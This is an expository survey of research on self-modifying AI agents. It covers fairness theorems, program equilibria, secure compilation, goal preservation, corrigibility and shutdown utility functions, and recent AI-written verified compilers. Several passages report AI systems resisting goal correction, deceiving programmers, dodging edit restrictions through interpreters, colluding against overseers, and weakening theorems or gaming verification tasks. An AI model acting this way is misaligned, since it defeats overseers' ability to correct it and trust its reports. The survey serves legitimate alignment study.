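Under Policy Fairness, if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), the agent expects the same utility from π₁ and π₂. This is the condition above, with eff in place of beh. For example, it would be fair to penalise agents for walking east, because they can walk another way, but unfair to penalise them for being written in C++ instead of Python. Demski and colleagues think that any theorem of this kind needs a fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for keeping their design. Their version concerns the utility the agent expects, so an agent can satisfy it and still be mistaken about its surroundings.

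### What fairness proves about self-modification

The first theorem is about updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it observed anything. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the entire table at once. The theorem states that under Policy Fairness, this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy:

1. Let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modifying actions.
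2. Applying eff again therefore changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. This means that π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy that leaves the table alone.

The theorem leaves the agent indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may still do so. Demski and colleagues instead find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust a decision it will make later. Powerful agents can't realistically plan for every situation in this way.

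UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, when the relevant observation arrives, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, with no memory of its first choice the second time. It receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, the expected value is 10q dollars for green and 5(1 − q) dollars for red. It therefore presses red whenever q is below one third, even though two greens would earn more. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself to coordinate its choices.

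The second theorem rules out these cases by assuming Policy Coordination: if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it must also look at least as good as the agent's own choice in that situation. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the original, so under Policy Coordination each action in the effective version looks at least as good as the agent's own choice. None of these actions is self-modifying, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

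Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this too, because the agent trusts its later choices only as a result of the new assumption that it considers them good. A third theorem relies more on the agent's knowledge of its own decision rule, but it allows each rewrite to change only one entry in the table. It also requires the agent to know how good a later choice will be before knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. All three theorems assume some form of fairness.

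### When others can read the code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other program's text. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls a stable combination of programs a program equilibrium. Researchers now call the study of such games open-source game theory.

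Now suppose the agent correctly recompiles its program and its partner doesn't. The partner's program finds a different text and defects. The agent's result depends on whether its program contains a copy of the original text to compare with, or opens its own file each time:

| Who recompiles | Program contains the original text | Program opens its own file |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 each | 3 each |
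| Only the agent | Agent 0, partner 5 | 1 each |
| Both, in the same way | 1 each | 3 each |

In the first column, the successor is a faithful translation, so it still recognises its partner's text and cooperates, but the partner no longer recognises the successor's text. In the second column, the program takes its own text as an input, so recompiling the program changes that input. Some real computer systems similarly penalise rewrites by running only programs whose files match an approved fingerprint.

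Other partners respond to how their opponent behaves. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, until the chain reaches a program that cooperates outright and the others copy it. With ε = 5 percent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this type respond identically to opponents that behave identically. A correct recompilation therefore preserves cooperation with such a partner, provided the new program isn't too slow to simulate.

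A third kind of partner looks for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs. If we ignore the limit, then if there is a proof that both copies cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. "If this is provable, then it is true" therefore holds for the statement "both cooperate", and by Löb's theorem the statement is provable.

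DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, but a rewrite may still prevent cooperation if it makes the proof of cooperation too long. A verified compiler could help, because the proof could combine a fact about the source program with the compiler's correctness theorem. The combined proof would still have to fit within the length limit.

Partners often know less than a program's full code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this with a transparency map, which assigns to each program the belief that its partner will form about it. The partner's choice then depends only on that belief, so Policy Fairness holds if programs with the same behaviour always produce the same belief. A partner who can only test the program's responses would satisfy this condition, but one who can tell which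 company or family of models it came from might not. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. Cooperation in the paper represents AI agents colluding against their overseers, so people may sometimes want a rewrite to disrupt it.

### When others react to speed or cost

A trading agent buys 10,000 shares a day for a client from a dealer who charges 2 cents a share above the fair price, so the client pays $200 a day more than the shares are worth. Once a day, news raises the fair price by 10 cents, and the dealer needs 5 milliseconds to update the offer. The agent tries to buy another 1,000 shares whenever the offer is at least 5 cents below the fair price.

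The old version of the agent takes 8 milliseconds to respond, so the outdated offer is always gone by then. A successor that sends the same orders for the same readings takes 3 milliseconds. It buys the 1,000 shares at 8 cents below the fair price and gains $80. The dealer notices the losses and starts charging 4 cents above the fair price. The successor is also cheap to run, so 19 other traders start using copies of it, and each copy is equally likely to get the 1,000 shares.

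| Situation | Ordinary purchases | Average gain from outdated offers | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | −$200 | $0 | −$200 |
| Faster successor | −$200 | $80 | −$120 |
| Dealer raises the charge | −$400 | $60 | −$340 |
| Nineteen others run copies | −$400 | $3 | −$397 |

An acceptance check that ran both versions on recorded prices would find no difference. Adding running time to the semantics would reveal the difference in speed, but a check that assumed everyone else would behave as before would predict the second row and accept the successor. Predicting the last two rows requires a model of how the dealer and the other traders will react. A brief test of one successor could also easily miss the mistake, because the first results are good.

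### When the surroundings break the proof's assumptions

Engineers who verify one part of a larger system usually prove that the part provides a guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy an assumption A. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, lets separate teams verify separate parts, as long as each part guarantees what the others assume.

For example, suppose the vaccine store has a backup generator:

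| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | No power cut lasts more than an hour | It never draws more than 5 kilowatts |
| Generator | The controller never draws more than 5 kilowatts | No power cut lasts more than an hour |

Each part's guarantee depends on the other's, so engineers avoid circular reasoning by proving that each part keeps its guarantee at any given moment if its assumption has held at all earlier moments. Neither part can then be the first to fail, so by induction neither ever fails.

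A successor can safely replace the controller if it assumes no more about its environment than the controller did and guarantees at least as much. Suppose a successor starts two compressors at once to cool the store faster. It controls the temperature better than the old controller, but the compressors together draw 8 kilowatts and overload the generator. An acceptance check would catch this only if the controller's specification included the limit on power. In an open environment, other people and machines may rely on behaviour of the old controller that nobody has written down.

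The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when A is false. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) constructs a compiler that shows how much this can matter. The source language has the values "true" and "false", which the compiler represents as 0 and 1. If a source function expects one of these values, the compiled function behaves correctly on 0 and 1, runs forever on 2, and prints 42 on any higher number. The compiler meets the usual standards of correctness, because callers that behave like source programs send only 0 or 1. But a function that could never print 42 in the source language will do so if some other program sends it a 3.

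### Proofs that cover hostile surroundings

Compiler researchers have studied this problem because real programs often run alongside code that someone else wrote. They call that code the context, and they want guarantees that hold even if an attacker wrote it.

Abadi (1998), in *Protection in Programming-Language Translations*, suggests a standard called full abstraction. Two programs are equivalent in a language if no context written in that language can tell them apart. A translation is fully abstract if it turns equivalent programs into equivalent programs, and non-equivalent ones into non-equivalent ones. Preserving equivalence matters for security because it means that an attacker who works with the translated code can't learn more than one who works with the source.

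Abadi shows that the Java compilers of the time didn't meet this standard. A Java programmer can mark a variable as private, so that code outside its class can't read it. Java also allows one class inside another, and the inner class may read the outer one's private variables. The language Java compiles to had no inner classes, so the compiler moved the inner class out and added a small function that let it read the variable. Other code in the same package could also call that function, so two objects that differed only in a private value were equivalent in Java but not after compilation.

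However, full abstraction preserves only equivalences. The compiler that prints 42 still maps equivalent programs to equivalent programs, because its bad behaviour is the same for every function of that type and so doesn't help a context to tell two of them apart. Abate and colleagues therefore propose to preserve properties directly. Write C[P] for a program P linked with a context C, and P↓ for the compiled version of P. A compiler robustly preserves a property if the following holds for every P:

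If C[P] has the property for every source context C, then D[P↓] has it for every target context D.

Requiring this for all trace properties is equivalent to requiring that whenever an attacking target context makes P↓ produce a particular run, some source context can make P produce the same run. If no source context could, P would satisfy the property "this run never happens", but P↓ would violate it.

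Abate and colleagues define a series of such standards. The stronger ones require the compiled program to withstand more:

| What should survive | Example | What the program must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Trace properties | It never prints 42 | Its data, from tampering |
| Hyperproperties | It doesn't reveal a password | Its data, from reading as well |
| Relations between programs | The successor prints the same as its parent | Its code, from reading as well |

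To show why the last row is different, they consider a compiler that leaves programs unchanged and a target language whose contexts can read code. Two programs both print whatever number the context sends them, and differ only in a line that never runs. In the source language, they always print the same number. In the target language, a context can read their code and send 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The same problem arises with a partner who cooperates only with identical text. If contexts can read everything about a program's code, only programs with identical text remain equivalent.

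Keeping a program's code secret is difficult. Programs may have to be padded to a standard size, and an attacker who can measure time may still tell them apart. Preserving safety properties, such as never printing 42, is more practical. Schlosser, Thibault and Hrițcu (2026), in *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation*, prove in Rocq that a compiler can preserve such properties even when hostile code can read the program's instructions. In their setting, one component could learn about another by requesting memory before and after calling it and comparing the two addresses. A larger gap suggests that the other component also requested memory. They prevent this leak by giving each component its own region of memory.

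### What "every context" means

There are infinitely many contexts, so nobody can check them one by one. But each is a finite text built from a fixed list of constructs, such as function calls and conditional statements. A proof can therefore show how to translate each construct back into the source language and conclude by induction that every target context corresponds to a source context. This method requires a known target language, because the language determines the list of constructs. Adding a construct to it, such as an instruction that reads code, can make the theorem false.

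*Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) proves that a translation from part of a language called F* meets the strongest of these standards. Its main example is a verified wrapper for an unverified AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent work on it, reads the file again and runs a validation test. If the wrapper reports success, the contents from the second reading passed the test, whatever the agent did.

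Here "whatever the agent did" means whatever it could do in a small language whose programs can open, read, write and close files, and always finish. The language has no background processes, so an agent can't change the file after the test. An agent on an ordinary computer might be able to. The guarantee would still hold for what the wrapper read, but the user probably cares about the file that is left afterwards.

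### Can the real world be a context?

The best argument for treating the world as a context is that we only need to know how it can affect the program, not how it works. If the world can affect the program only through a fixed set of inputs, a proof that covers every possible series of inputs covers every possible world. Leroy uses this idea when he models the outside world as a function W. A controller that provably never sends the command "heat" won't send it in any world that affects the controller only through its sensors. To be cautious, designers can also make the proof cover contexts that could never exist.

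The world also affects programs in other ways, since people can read the code, change the memory or cut the power. Abadi notes that small programs downloaded from the web usually can't be protected from the system that runs them. Abate and colleagues distinguish the context, which is a piece of program, from the environment, whose behaviour a programming language often can't model beyond the events in the trace. Their theorems quantify over contexts in this narrower sense.

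A more basic difficulty is that most goals concern the world itself. In some contexts, somebody props the vaccine store's door open on a hot day, and no controller can keep the store below 8 degrees. Robust preservation requires the successor to achieve the goal only if the original agent achieves it in every context, so here it allows a successor that never achieves the goal. Designers can exclude such contexts by assuming that the door stays shut, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

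Treating the world as a context therefore works best for limits on what the agent itself does through a narrow, controlled interface. It works poorly for results the agent is supposed to bring about, unless there is also a reliable model of its environment.

Designers can sometimes make the environment fairer by hiding what others might react to. For example, they could have the trading agent hold every order until 8 milliseconds after the reading. The dealer would then see no difference between the old version and its successor, and the client would again pay $200 a day. But the successor could no longer profit from its speed, even if the dealer would never have reacted to it.

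## Would an agent choose to keep its goal, and what if that goal is wrong?

An acceptance check can stop an agent from installing a successor with a different goal, but it doesn't make the agent want to keep its goal. Compilers don't raise this problem because they have no preferences about the programs they translate. An agent that expects to gain from a new goal has a reason to look for a way around the check, so designers would rather build one that doesn't want to change its goal.

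### Why an agent might protect its goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses actions by their predicted effect on its present goal, and changing that goal is one such action. A successor with a different goal will usually achieve less of the present one, so the agent rejects the change. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would then act against what it now values.

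The talk lists three exceptions. A utility function may refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the agent's stored function has the value zero. An agent may save memory by deleting parts of a large utility function that it doesn't expect to need. And an agent in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would be harmful to the agent, and showing it to its opponents, who then have a reason to leave the agent alone. The first two are unlikely to matter, but the third could arise wherever others can read the agent's code.

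Omohundro also describes how hard it would be to stop an agent that did want to change itself. If its designers kept it from editing its own code, it could build a second program to do the forbidden work. It could also add an interpreter on top of its code and edit only what the interpreter runs.

### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent judges a change by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens when the agent doesn't. In the paper's model, the agent has a utility function u and a policy π, and each action may replace them with u′ and π′ from the next step onwards. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. V is the value of all later steps, and E is the average over what the agent may observe.

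| Agent | Value of an action | Scores the future by | Expects later actions from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′ + γV(π)] | the utility function it will have then | its present policy |
| Ignorant | E[u + γV(π)] | its present utility function | its present policy |
| Realistic | E[u + γV(π′)] | its present utility function | the policy it will have then |

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the vaccine-store agent earns 1 point for each day it keeps the store in range, which it does on 90 percent of days. It could switch to a utility function that gives 1 point a day whatever happens. Its successor would then have no reason to run the compressor, and the store would stay in range on only 20 percent of days.

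| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | 9 | 2.7 |

The hedonistic agent switches, because a full point every day adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can do better by this agent's standard. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to keep acting as it does now, so it might switch by accident. The realistic agent predicts that switching would lead to one more day of good control followed by neglect, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7, so it keeps its goal.

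Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. They prove by induction that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts equally well by the original utility function. Suppose the present policy is optimal but installs a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The model gives every observation some probability, so keeping the first policy would have had a higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the present policy is optimal.

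*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues also cover agents that break ties arbitrarily. They assume that neither the utility function nor the agent's observations depend on the modification, an assumption close to the fairness condition of Demski and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent corrupting its observations. A chess agent that wouldn't touch its utility function might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

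### Small mistakes can grow

Real agents don't always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose first choice may fall short of the best one by up to ε points in total expected value. They prove that by step t, its successor may be losing as much as

min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

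points compared with the original policy. The reason is discounting. A loss of δ points at step t counts as only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ at the first step, so the agent may overlook it as long as γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ is at most ε.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 days. The vaccine-store agent could install a successor that works perfectly for 66 days and then switches the compressor off permanently. Valued from day 67, this loses everything, up to 10 points, but discounted back to the first day the loss is less than 0.01.

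Errors in what the agent knows don't grow in this way. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, an agent that otherwise chooses perfectly loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 points in this example, however often it rewrites itself. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits on the loss from errors in its predictions and discount rate. Such an agent keeps making the best choices by its almost correct standard, so it never installs a successor that is worse by that standard.

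These are worst cases, and the authors don't expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. The loss is also small for anyone who really cares 1,000 times less about day 67 than about today. But designers often use discounting only because it makes planning easier. Those designers would need an acceptance check that requires good choices on every future day, instead of a good discounted total.

### Preserving a mistake

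The limit of 0.2 points applies only if the utility function is nearly right in every situation. A goal that leaves something out can be completely wrong in some situations. Suppose the designers wrote "keep the store below 8 degrees" and forgot the lower limit. The agent may freeze the vaccine, and freezing ruins many kinds of vaccine. If the designers then try to add the lower limit, a realistic agent will resist, because a successor that also has to avoid freezing will go above 8 degrees slightly more often.

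*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent may know its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have reason to stop them from correcting the mistake, or to deceive them. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with realistic agents. A verified compiler also preserves the programmer's mistakes, but the programmer can still correct the source code and compile it again.

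### Evidence from systems with proofs

Formally verified systems can have mistakes in their specifications. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of the same data on several servers. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. None was in the protocols that coordinate the servers, where unverified systems of this kind have many bugs.

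One of the specification bugs shows what could go wrong in a self-modifying agent. A system called IronFleet carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. A single request to add 1 to a counter could then have added 2. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. The protection had survived because nobody had a reason to remove it, but an agent looking for a faster successor would have one.

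In the other system with a specification bug, a check tested a condition that the program had already established, so it always passed. The worst tool bug was in a script that failed to detect the message "prover died" and then reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted "false".

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and people wrote all three. In *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did the rewriting. People wrote the basic safety rules for each kind of program, and the agents added descriptions of the software libraries it used. The team froze these rules before the agents started on the programs. The agents then translated each program into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and repaired it until the proof succeeded.

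| Programs | Proved safe | Passed a separate safety test | Still did their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 graphics-processor routines | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 terminal scripts | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| 20 robot-arm tasks | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The 18 scripts that failed the separate test mostly had problems with access privileges or concurrent operations, which the frozen rules didn't fully describe. With the robot arm, the agents often removed any movement whose effects were hard to prove safe. The arm then broke no rules but didn't do its task. When Wu and colleagues had the agents work out what success meant for each task and take it into account, 11 of the 20 programs did at least as well as the originals, and all 20 remained safe. These success conditions only guided the repairs, and the proofs didn't cover them.

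Twenty tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the cause is clear and would apply to any agent that searches for successors it can prove safe. If the specification leaves out part of the purpose, the program that is easiest to prove safe may be one that no longer serves that part.

People can look for such gaps before they rely on a specification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. The tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to rediscover the gap in IronFleet. It can only reveal missing requirements that the present program already meets.

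AI systems can help with this work too. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, prepared 12 pairs of small programs, all with successful proofs, and one program in each pair had a hidden defect. An AI auditor found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound programs. In a separate experiment, though, AI agents that had to specify a loop for adding numbers proved claims that covered only inputs of zero or less. An auditor can catch this when a short task description settles what the program should do, but nobody has such a description for most goals in an open environment.

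### Get the goal right first

One response is to postpone self-modification until people are confident in the goal. Engineers would then have to prove that the first agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and that every successor pursues the same utility function. They would also need a reliable way to translate the goal when the agent's model of the world changes. No theorem can establish that the utility function expresses what people want, because that isn't a statement about programs.

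Designers could try to avoid this by giving the agent a goal that it has to learn about, such as "do what the owner wants". If learning replaces the utility function, a realistic agent will modify itself to stop learning, because adopting the later functions scores poorly under its present one. The utility function therefore has to stay fixed, with new evidence changing only the agent's estimate of which actions score well under it.

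The most serious objection is that the rule for interpreting the evidence is then fixed as well. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain how to do so. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. It would treat their unhappiness as evidence about satisfaction, but not about whether satisfaction was the right thing to maximise. Some initial choice therefore has to be right, however much the agent learns.

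### Preserve only the ability to correct the system

A second response is to preserve something smaller than the goal. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also ensure that its successors and any other agents it builds are corrigible, which makes corrigibility an invariant. A mistake in the goal would then do less harm, because people could still correct it.

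Soares and colleagues tried to find a utility function that would make an agent want to be corrigible about a shutdown button. Let U<sub>N</sub> be its normal utility and U<sub>S</sub> a utility that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U<sub>N</sub>. If somebody does, it receives U<sub>S</sub> + f, where f depends on the agent's earlier action:

f = (expected U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses) − (expected U<sub>S</sub> if somebody presses)

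The agent then expects the same total in both cases, so it won't pay anything to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it. However, it won't pay anything to keep its successors obedient either. Suppose it can build a successor that ignores the button or a slightly less efficient one that obeys it:

| Successor | U<sub>N</sub> | U<sub>S</sub> | f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
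| Ignores the button | 9.01 | 0 | 9.01 | 9.01 |
| Obeys the button | 9.00 | 100 | −91.00 | 9.00 |

The agent prefers the disobedient successor whether or not it expects anyone to press the button. Making U<sub>S</sub> larger doesn't help, because f cancels the increase exactly.

The same formula gives the agent a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose U<sub>N</sub> is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 points instead of 5.

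Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements. An online comment, *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, describes a 2019 proof that a particular agent meets six requirements under stated boundary conditions. Five of the six come from Soares and colleagues.

Another option is to put corrigibility into the acceptance check and leave the utility function unchanged. emberian does this in svenvs, the project built around the Candle proof checker. Its one permanent requirement is that the operator can always bring the system back to a state called "home". A computer can check this if the system has finitely many states. It starts a list with the home states, adds every state from which the operator can force a move to one already on the list, and repeats until the list stops growing. The agent may do anything that keeps the system in a listed state.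 It may even redesign its off-switch if it proves the new one is no weaker and still works before a deadline.

Only the definition of "home" is frozen, and emberian acknowledges that the guarantee depends on that definition. If "home" means that the vaccine store's thermostat is back at its default setting, the agent may spoil all the vaccine before anyone resets the thermostat. If "home" also requires the vaccine to be unspoiled, the designers have to specify much of the original goal after all.

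Corrigibility is difficult mainly because it depends on people as well as programs. Engineers could prove that a shutdown command works on every successor, but the operators will use it only if they know that something is wrong. Soares and colleagues warn that penalising deception gives an agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. "Shut down" is also hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping all its machinery at once may endanger people nearby. Even so, corrigibility is probably the most promising of the three responses to combine with proof, because it doesn't require the designers to get the whole goal right in advance.

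### Let the goal change slowly

Goertzel, who develops AI systems intended to reach general intelligence, rejects both permanent goals and unchangeable safeguards. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) argues that human goals are ambiguous and keep evolving, and that a system's adaptable parts will find ways around its fixed ones. The system might also persuade or bribe someone to change the fixed parts. Goertzel would instead give the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

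The simplest metagoal makes each change smaller than the last. If G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, and d measures how far apart two sets of goals are, the system tries to ensure that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

for some fixed interval N and some c below 1. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.8, all the changes together add up to less than 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. In practice, Goertzel expects random events to keep disturbing the goals, so that small changes continue indefinitely. A looser version, "moderated goal evolution", deliberately allows continuing change at a limited pace.

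To guarantee stability, someone would have to prove that the system's development brings any two possible starting points closer together on average. Goertzel sketches an argument for this and lists seven ways it could fail, including rare extreme events and a poor choice of d. In the vaccine store, raising the lower limit from 2 to 5 degrees and lowering it to −1 are both three-degree changes, but only lowering it lets the vaccine freeze. Goertzel doesn't expect absolute guarantees and aims only to make good development more likely.

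The metagoal also needs protection. Everitt and colleagues' argument implies that a realistic agent that valued only its present goals would delete a metagoal that allowed those goals to change. The agent therefore has to value the metagoal itself, so the metagoal has to be right from the start. Goertzel also considers versions in which the metagoal and even the measure d evolve gradually, but an acceptance check would then have no fixed standard to apply.

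The most important objection is that a speed limit doesn't control direction. A thousand changes of size 0.01 can move the goals by 10 units, twice as far as the shrinking changes in the example could ever take them. Slow change gives people more time to notice a problem, but this helps only if they can still correct the system.

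## How far does this apply to the AI systems of today?

A typical AI agent today is a large neural network surrounded by ordinary code. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. The surrounding code, or scaffolding, supplies the network's instructions, runs the tools it calls and stores its notes. A self-improving agent might rewrite ordinary software, its own scaffolding or its weights. Proof now works well for ordinary software, partly for scaffolding, and hardly at all for weights.

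### Proofs about ordinary code have become cheap

CompCert's proof took about three person-years. In 2026, AI agents produced comparable proofs in weeks. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that the coding agent Claude Code wrote and proved correct in Lean under Rinard's supervision. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* introduces Solidus, a planned compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for blockchain programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries.

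| | Axon | Solidus | 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof guarantees | The compiled program does only what the source allowed, and every well-formed program compiles | If the back end produces a program, its outputs match the source's for every input | The tested parts of each library exit without crashing on any input under 64 MB |
| What it leaves out | Reading the source text and printing the assembly code | The front end, which doesn't exist yet, and running costs | Threads, dynamic linking and hardware faults |
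| Effort | 34 days | Over 1,700 hours of agent time, costing about $150,000 | A few weeks |

Axon guarantees that every well-formed program compiles. This closes a gap in Leroy's definition, under which a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified. Axon's optimisations use credible compilation, so the agent can change them without a new proof. Rinard never examined the verified code. When he asked for ways to speed up the compiled programs, the agent suggested and tested a new rule for register allocation in less than an hour, and some programs ran up to 1.85 times as fast.

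Someone still has to check that the theorems are the intended ones. Rinard found that when a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and explained why this was acceptable. A proof checker can flag an unfinished proof, but it will accept a valid proof of a weakened theorem. Paradigm had a similar experience with Solidus. No human read or wrote any of the code, but people had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, because leaving this to agents tended to lead to drift or to agents gaming the task.

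The Solidus agents also spent days trying to prove that two programs were equivalent in every state of one particular model of the outside world. The researchers suggested an easier proof of a stronger claim, that the programs are equivalent however the world works, as long as the same call always gets the same reply. This is essentially Leroy's function W, and it has the same limitation. For example, the proof ignores the fees that users pay to run a program, and Solidus produces almost three times as much code as the standard compiler.

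The library proofs started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 such tests would end without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs concern compiled code on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude also patched some bugs during the work. The proofs don't establish that the libraries give correct answers, except where a test checks this, so a library that unpacked every compressed file into an empty one might pass.

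The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines, or 600,000 for each compiled program. It also describes a stronger result: Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. The interpreter agreed with the standard version of Python on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases.

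Proving properties of compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason for a similar project on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V ones. Other parts of the trusted base can still fail. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes a night of automated attacks on a compression library with proofs in Lean. After about 106 million test runs, Claude had found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that as proofs take less effort, specifications and models become the bottleneck.

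These projects don't yet meet Chlipala's challenge. Neither Axon nor Solidus can compile itself, and the agents that wrote them were not rewriting themselves. But the projects greatly weaken one practical objection to proof-based self-modification, that the proofs would take too much work.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

The best-known systems that rewrite themselves don't use proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests on programming tasks, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove for most changes that the change is beneficial. For example, a new tool may help one model and hinder another.

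Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The system discards the new agent if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code. Otherwise it tests the agent and adds it to the archive.

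After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviews its own solutions. The underlying language model stayed the same, so all the gain came from changes to the scaffolding. The system also couldn't change how it managed the archive or chose parents.

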